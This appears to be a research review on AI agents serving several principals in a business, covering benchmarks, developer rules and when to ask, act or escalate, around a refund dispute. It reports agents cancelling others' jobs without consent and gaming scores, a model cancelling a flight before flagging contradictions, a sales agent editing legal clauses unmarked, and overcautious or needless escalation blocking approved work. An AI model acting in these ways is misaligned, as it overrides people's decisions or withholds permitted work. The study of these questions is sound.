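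The teams seem to have struggled mainly because no agent took charge of ranking the jobs. As groups grew from 4 people to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value. In groups of 4 and 8, teams with a lead agent outperformed the single agent. Ranking was also a problem when four programmers' agents had to get fixes tested and merged before a release. The team achieved 81% of the possible value, compared with 92% for the single agent, because the team rarely handled the most valuable fixes first.

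In a fully booked clinic, each patient had an agent, and fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Claude Opus 5's agents often gave the urgent patient a later day instead. The team of agents succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The team's success rate rose to 95.3% when the researchers told every agent in it not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call.

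The last setting involved group food orders and bookings in which one person had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as teams did. In teams, the request was almost always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. With Claude Opus 5, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed attempts, while trying again without that block fixed 45%.

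This is good evidence that a shared agent coordinates better, but in the two settings with a shared budget or deadline, the researchers had given every piece of work a value, so an agent could score well by dropping whatever was worth least. Finance and support have no agreed value for a customer's three-day wait. A high group score can also hide behavior that people would resent. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

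A shared agent also learns every department's confidential information. Finance may not want to explain its fraud checks to an agent that answers support's questions, especially if the agent gets worse at keeping information private over a long conversation, as Claude Sonnet 5 did.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should handle conflicting instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three types of principals for Claude: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should normally trust them in that order, though not strictly, since users have some entitlements that an operator can't remove.

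A person's type depends on their role in the conversation, not on who they are. If a contractor in finance writes the retailer's system message, the agent treats the contractor as an operator and the chief executive who types a question into the chat as a user. The head of support and the finance director would both be users too, so the three types alone don't settle their disagreement.

The operator can fill this gap. It can widen or narrow what users are allowed to change, though it can't give them more trust than it has itself, and it can tell Claude to believe what users say about their jobs. The retailer could tell Claude that finance decides when to hold a payment and support decides what to tell the customer. Claude should generally follow such instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them.

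OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and each has an authority level that guides which one the model should prioritize. Zhang and colleagues count five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline.

The levels in these documents mainly separate the company that makes the model, the business that deploys it and the people who use it. Muses-Bench also ranks the users themselves, using the prompt, as the deploying business could. It requires strict obedience to that ranking, whereas Askell and colleagues want Claude to use judgment, and to refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously wrong.

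One of the constitution's rules could favor one department if an agent applied it too broadly. Claude should be warier of an unverified message claiming to come from the operator if it unlocks new behavior than if it asks for more caution. This makes sense for a request to stop swearing. But "hold this refund" sounds more cautious than "pay this refund", so an agent that extended the rule to requests from colleagues would tend to side with finance, even though holding the refund might not be the cautious choice for a customer who needs the $250 for rent.

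Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the interests of people in a conversation who aren't its principals, without representing them. It should treat instructions in a document as information, not as commands. A memo in the retailer's files that sets a $200 threshold would therefore be evidence of what finance wanted at the time. Neither developer can know whether the threshold still applies or who may change it.

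### Finding out who decides

The benchmarks either specify whose instruction takes priority, as Muses-Bench does, or set up conflicts that have no right answer, as Pandey does. The retailer's situation is probably in between. Somebody may have the right to decide about large refunds, but the evidence for that could be an old email delegating the decision, a list of who approved last year's exceptions, or everyone in the office asking the same person.

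A test of whether an agent can find that person would have to scatter such evidence among a company's records and simulated staff. In some versions the decision would belong to finance, in others to support or a junior manager, and in others the company would not have assigned it to anyone. The agent would score a point for naming the right person, or for reporting that nobody has the authority when that is true. Without the unassigned cases, an agent that always picks the most senior person would do well in any company where rank and authority usually coincide. What the agent does after finding that a decision is unassigned would need a separate score.

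The interview studies include hidden facts but no disagreement among their simulated clients. In Muses-Bench, people disagree and some don't reveal their availability, but nobody's authority is hidden.

The people in these tests are also nearly all simulated. Yang and colleagues had human raters score 60 of their cases for plausibility, and the average was 4.2 out of 5. But the raters didn't work at the company or have to live with the outcome. Nobody has yet measured whether real colleagues would accept how an agent handled their dispute, or whether the department that lost would keep telling the agent the truth.

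## When should an agent ask, act or pass the decision on?

An agent that knows who decides still has to judge when a question is worth that person's time. Suppose the retailer's operations director approved the April policy, under which refunds of up to $200 go out within a day and larger ones become a provisional credit. A customer returns two $150 shirts in one parcel, and the policy doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole parcel. The agent is 70% sure that it applies to the parcel, in which case the customer should get a credit. A wrong action would cost the retailer $100, and asking would take $5 worth of somebody's time.

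### What a question is worth

If the agent acts on its own reading, its expected loss is 0.3 × $100 = $30. Asking costs $5, so if an answer will settle the matter, the agent should ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this comparison into a rule. An agent should pass a decision on when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

which here is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. At 97% confidence, the expected loss from acting would be only $3, so the agent should go ahead.

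They tested eight older models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender approved a loan, with one person delegating the work. They told each model how accurate such predictions usually are, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would pass half its decisions on. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which would pass most decisions on even if their predictions were always right. A model with a 53% threshold would usually act in the shirt case and take the $30 loss. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%.

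Answers can also be wrong. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's value as the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus that of the best action now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking.

Suppose a colleague is right about such rules 90% of the time. Following their answer cuts the expected loss to $10, or $15 including the cost of asking. But an answer from a colleague who is right only 70% of the time doesn't reduce the expected loss. If they agree with the agent, it does what it would have done anyway, and if they disagree, the two readings become equally likely, so switching gains nothing.

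Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with one user in each. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

### When the second answer contradicts the first

Now suppose the agent asks support, which says the limit applies to each item, and then finance, which says it applies to the parcel. If the agent treats them as equally reliable, their answers cancel out and it is 70% sure again. It has spent $10 and still faces an expected loss of $30, so it would have done better to act without asking.

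The agent has learned that the departments read the policy differently. More opinions won't settle the matter, because there may be no correct reading. The operations director's answer would settle it, because the director has the authority to decide what the policy means. Yang and colleagues warn that without a rule for such cases, a model may favor the more assertive wording.

Stakeholders could also dispute the $100 figure. If the agent wrongly pays cash, finance bears the risk of fraud. If it wrongly gives a credit, a customer waits and support handles the complaint. The two departments would probably assign different dollar values to these mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* avoids this problem because one person's preference defines the right answer.

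### Three kinds of uncertainty

An agent should work out what it lacks before it decides whom to ask:

| What is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | When did the parcel arrive? | Look it up in the carrier's scans, or ask the warehouse |
| The meaning of an instruction | Does the $200 limit apply to items or parcels? | Ask whoever wrote or approved the instruction |
| A choice between conflicting wishes | Should goods bought with a credit ship before a slow fraud check ends? | Refer it to whoever may decide |

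The wrong remedy wastes time or hides the problem. An agent can't learn from the carrier's records whether support or finance should give way, and it shouldn't ask the director to look up a delivery date. Asking what vague wording means can also uncover a conflict that the wording had hidden.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a similar division for agents that serve one user. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for that specific detail. If it can't confirm the state of a system, it makes one limited check and then hands the task to a person. If the next step would create a commitment that the user hasn't approved, it describes the step and waits for approval. They call this last case an authority gap, but it concerns one user's consent rather than a dispute between two people.

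### Does the agent need the answer?

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of other agents. They rewarded it according to how much the user's answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. They tested it with five agent models on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each with one simulated user. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training, the average was 2.6 questions per task and success fell slightly, from 23.6% to 23.0%. In a separate test, success was highest with a moderate limit on the number of questions, probably because long exchanges distracted the agent.

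Information gain measures how much an agent learns from an answer, not whether the answer changes what it should do. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the latter directly. An agent should act if at least one option is acceptable under every preference or objective that is still possible. It should ask if each possibility allows some option but no option is acceptable under all of them. If no option meets the constraints, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

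In the refund scores, for example, the provisional credit ranks first whenever the weight for finance is below 1.2. If everyone accepts a weight in that range, the agent doesn't need to know the exact value.

Li and colleagues gave models 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. GPT-6-Astra made the right choice in 92.57% of them. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should have acted. The prompt was part of the problem, since on another set of 540 matched pairs of tasks, spelling out what the answer had to contain raised the share of pairs GPT-6-Astra got fully right from 77% to 98%. These tasks include several people's preferences, but one prompt contains all the preferences and nobody disputes the result.

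### Stopping in time

Agents that carry out tasks with tools tend to make the opposite mistake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have one user on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs.

The models did worst on conflicts, averaging 28% when pieces of evidence contradicted each other and 33% when the user's constraints did. With contradictory constraints, they completed 90% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 41% of the tasks where they should have held back. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. When a problem surfaced during the work, 74% of the failures came after the model had seen the warning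 sign. Newer models may do better.

Telling a model to be careful can stop it from carrying out actions the user has already approved. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models through 120 simulated tasks in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had approved the action. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 approved actions with no special instruction, but only one when its prompt told it to pause before risky steps. They also tested a checkpoint, a program outside the model that intercepts each action and looks for missing details or approval. With the checkpoint, GPT-4o carried out 22 of the approved actions and blocked 90% of the hazardous ones, up from 53% with no special instruction.

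### Many questions for one person

The operations director has other work, and several agents may need answers at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that send their questions to the same person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search the records, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search while it waits for a reply, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

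An agent with other work should sometimes ask earlier, because it can keep working while it waits. The order in which a person should answer agents' questions also depends on which other questions are waiting. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not in the records. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for the third task.

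Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than the average costs of three simple rules, such as always asking. It also had the lowest average cost, once in a tie, when GPT-6.1 Sol did purchasing tasks and a script played the manager.

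All of this assumes a single principal who can say how urgent each task is. If support and finance compete for the director's time, somebody has to decide whose tasks come first, and a queue that puts fraud ahead of complaints already favors finance.

### What referral costs

An agent can ask about a rule once instead of asking about every case. Suppose 400 parcels a month raise the same question as the shirts. If the agent applies its own reading to all of them, it will be right every time or wrong every time, so it has a 30% chance of costing the retailer $40,000. Asking about each parcel would cost $2,000. Asking once about the rule would be worthwhile even if the director needed a $500 meeting to answer.

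Adding more agents to check a decision can cause more needless escalation. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains four versions of each of 600 situations drawn from sources such as accident reports. In each version, one person makes a request, and the model must comply, refuse or escalate. Eight older models escalated, on average, 3.79% of the cases they should have settled themselves. When three specialist agents gave their views first, the figure rose to 28.27%, and overall accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, so a more balanced team might escalate less.

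Delay also harms some stakeholders more than others, so any hold on a decision needs a deadline. While a refund dispute is unresolved, for example, the customer goes without the money but finance takes no risk.

An agent that refers decisions upward can also end up deferring to rank, even when the people who disagree know the work better than the senior manager. Sheshanarayana and Magar tested four versions of each request, varying the pressure, for example by making the request urgent or invoking authority. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same decision in all four versions in 85% of situations when it worked alone, and in 75% when it worked with the specialists.

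People may also check an agent's work less carefully once it has consulted them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people in which an assistant's recommendations contained planted errors. Participants who had first answered two clarifying questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had answered none. Each participant decided alone, but a busy director could make the same mistake.

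Acting alone can be worse, because the people who lose out may not know it happened. *EAIR* (2026), an account of risks in companies that use several agents, describes a sales agent that edits liability clauses reserved for the legal department. Legal then receives a draft with no changes marked. When an action is easy to undo and both departments can see it, an agent can reasonably go ahead and tell them. In a real conflict, it should pass the decision on if the action is hard to undo or the same dispute will keep coming back.

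### The refund case, to the end

In September, finance's new ten-day fraud checks break a condition support had set for accepting provisional credits. A customer has used a $250 credit to buy a coat. Support wants the retailer to ship the coat today, and finance wants to wait for the check.

The evidence on what an agent should do is uneven. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, still lists resolving conflicts among several principals as a topic for future research.

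| Step | In the refund case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Pay refunds of up to $200, give credits, and tell customers when their checks should end | Li and colleagues tested acting on an option that every possibility allows, but nobody objected |
| Hold | Keep the coat, as the April policy requires | Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested blocking unapproved actions, with one user |
| Look up | Find out how long checks take and how many customers are waiting | Wang and colleagues tested searching while a question waits, with one principal |
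| Ask the departments | Give them two days to agree on new terms | Proposal |
| Refer | Send the dispute to the operations director | Sheshanarayana and Magar tested whether models escalate, but not whether they find the right person |
| Allow a challenge | Let the losing department contest the result | Proposal |

Before referring the dispute, the agent should check that the director still has authority over it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) suggests recording the operations each principal may perform and the binding decisions each may make, along with what these apply to and whose approval they need.

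If nobody has authority over the dispute, the agent should report this and ask the chief executive to choose someone to decide. Independent companies that share a project may have nobody above them. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol, would then let them settle the dispute by mutual agreement, an arbitration policy fixed in advance, or an arbiter everyone accepts.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a handoff means something only if its trigger, recipient, evidence and stopping effect are known. Of the 63 public artifacts it examined, only 17 set out clear limits on authority. Here the trigger is the departments' failure to agree within two days, and the coat stays in the warehouse until the director answers. The evidence could fit on one page, with links to the records so that the director doesn't depend on the agent's summary. Support and finance should both check it first:

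- **Question:** May the retailer ship goods bought with a provisional credit before the fraud check ends?
- **What changed:** Checks took up to three days in April and now take ten.
- **Support's position:** Customers shouldn't wait ten days for a replacement. Support accepted credits only for shorter checks.
- **Finance's position:** The new checks are more accurate, and the retailer may never recover goods once it has shipped them.
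- **Options:** Keep the hold, ship after five days whether or not the check has ended, or use the quicker checks for refunds of up to $300.
- **Unknown:** How much fraud the slower checks prevent.

Suppose the director chooses to ship after five days. The agent should send the director the new rule with an example, such as "a coat bought on Monday ships on Saturday even if the check is still running", and ask for confirmation. This lets the director notice a mistake that the earlier questions might have hidden. The agent should then tell both departments the decision and the reason, and keep finance's objection in the record. *EAIR* warns of approvals that are recorded as unanimous after a reviewer's dissent has disappeared.

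Finance now needs a way to contest the decision other than quietly messaging the agent. It could ask the director to reconsider if it has new evidence, such as losses on shipped goods above an agreed amount. If finance believes that the agent misreported its position, or that the director had no right to decide, someone else, perhaps the chief executive, should hear the complaint. The new rule would stay in force in the meantime, though the director could pause shipments of the most expensive goods. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that public artifacts seldom connect concerns about authority to a way to contest decisions.

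This process can also harm the customer, who has no say in it. If the check ends in a refusal, the customer can see from legal's recorded reason what to dispute, and someone outside the fraud team should hear the dispute.
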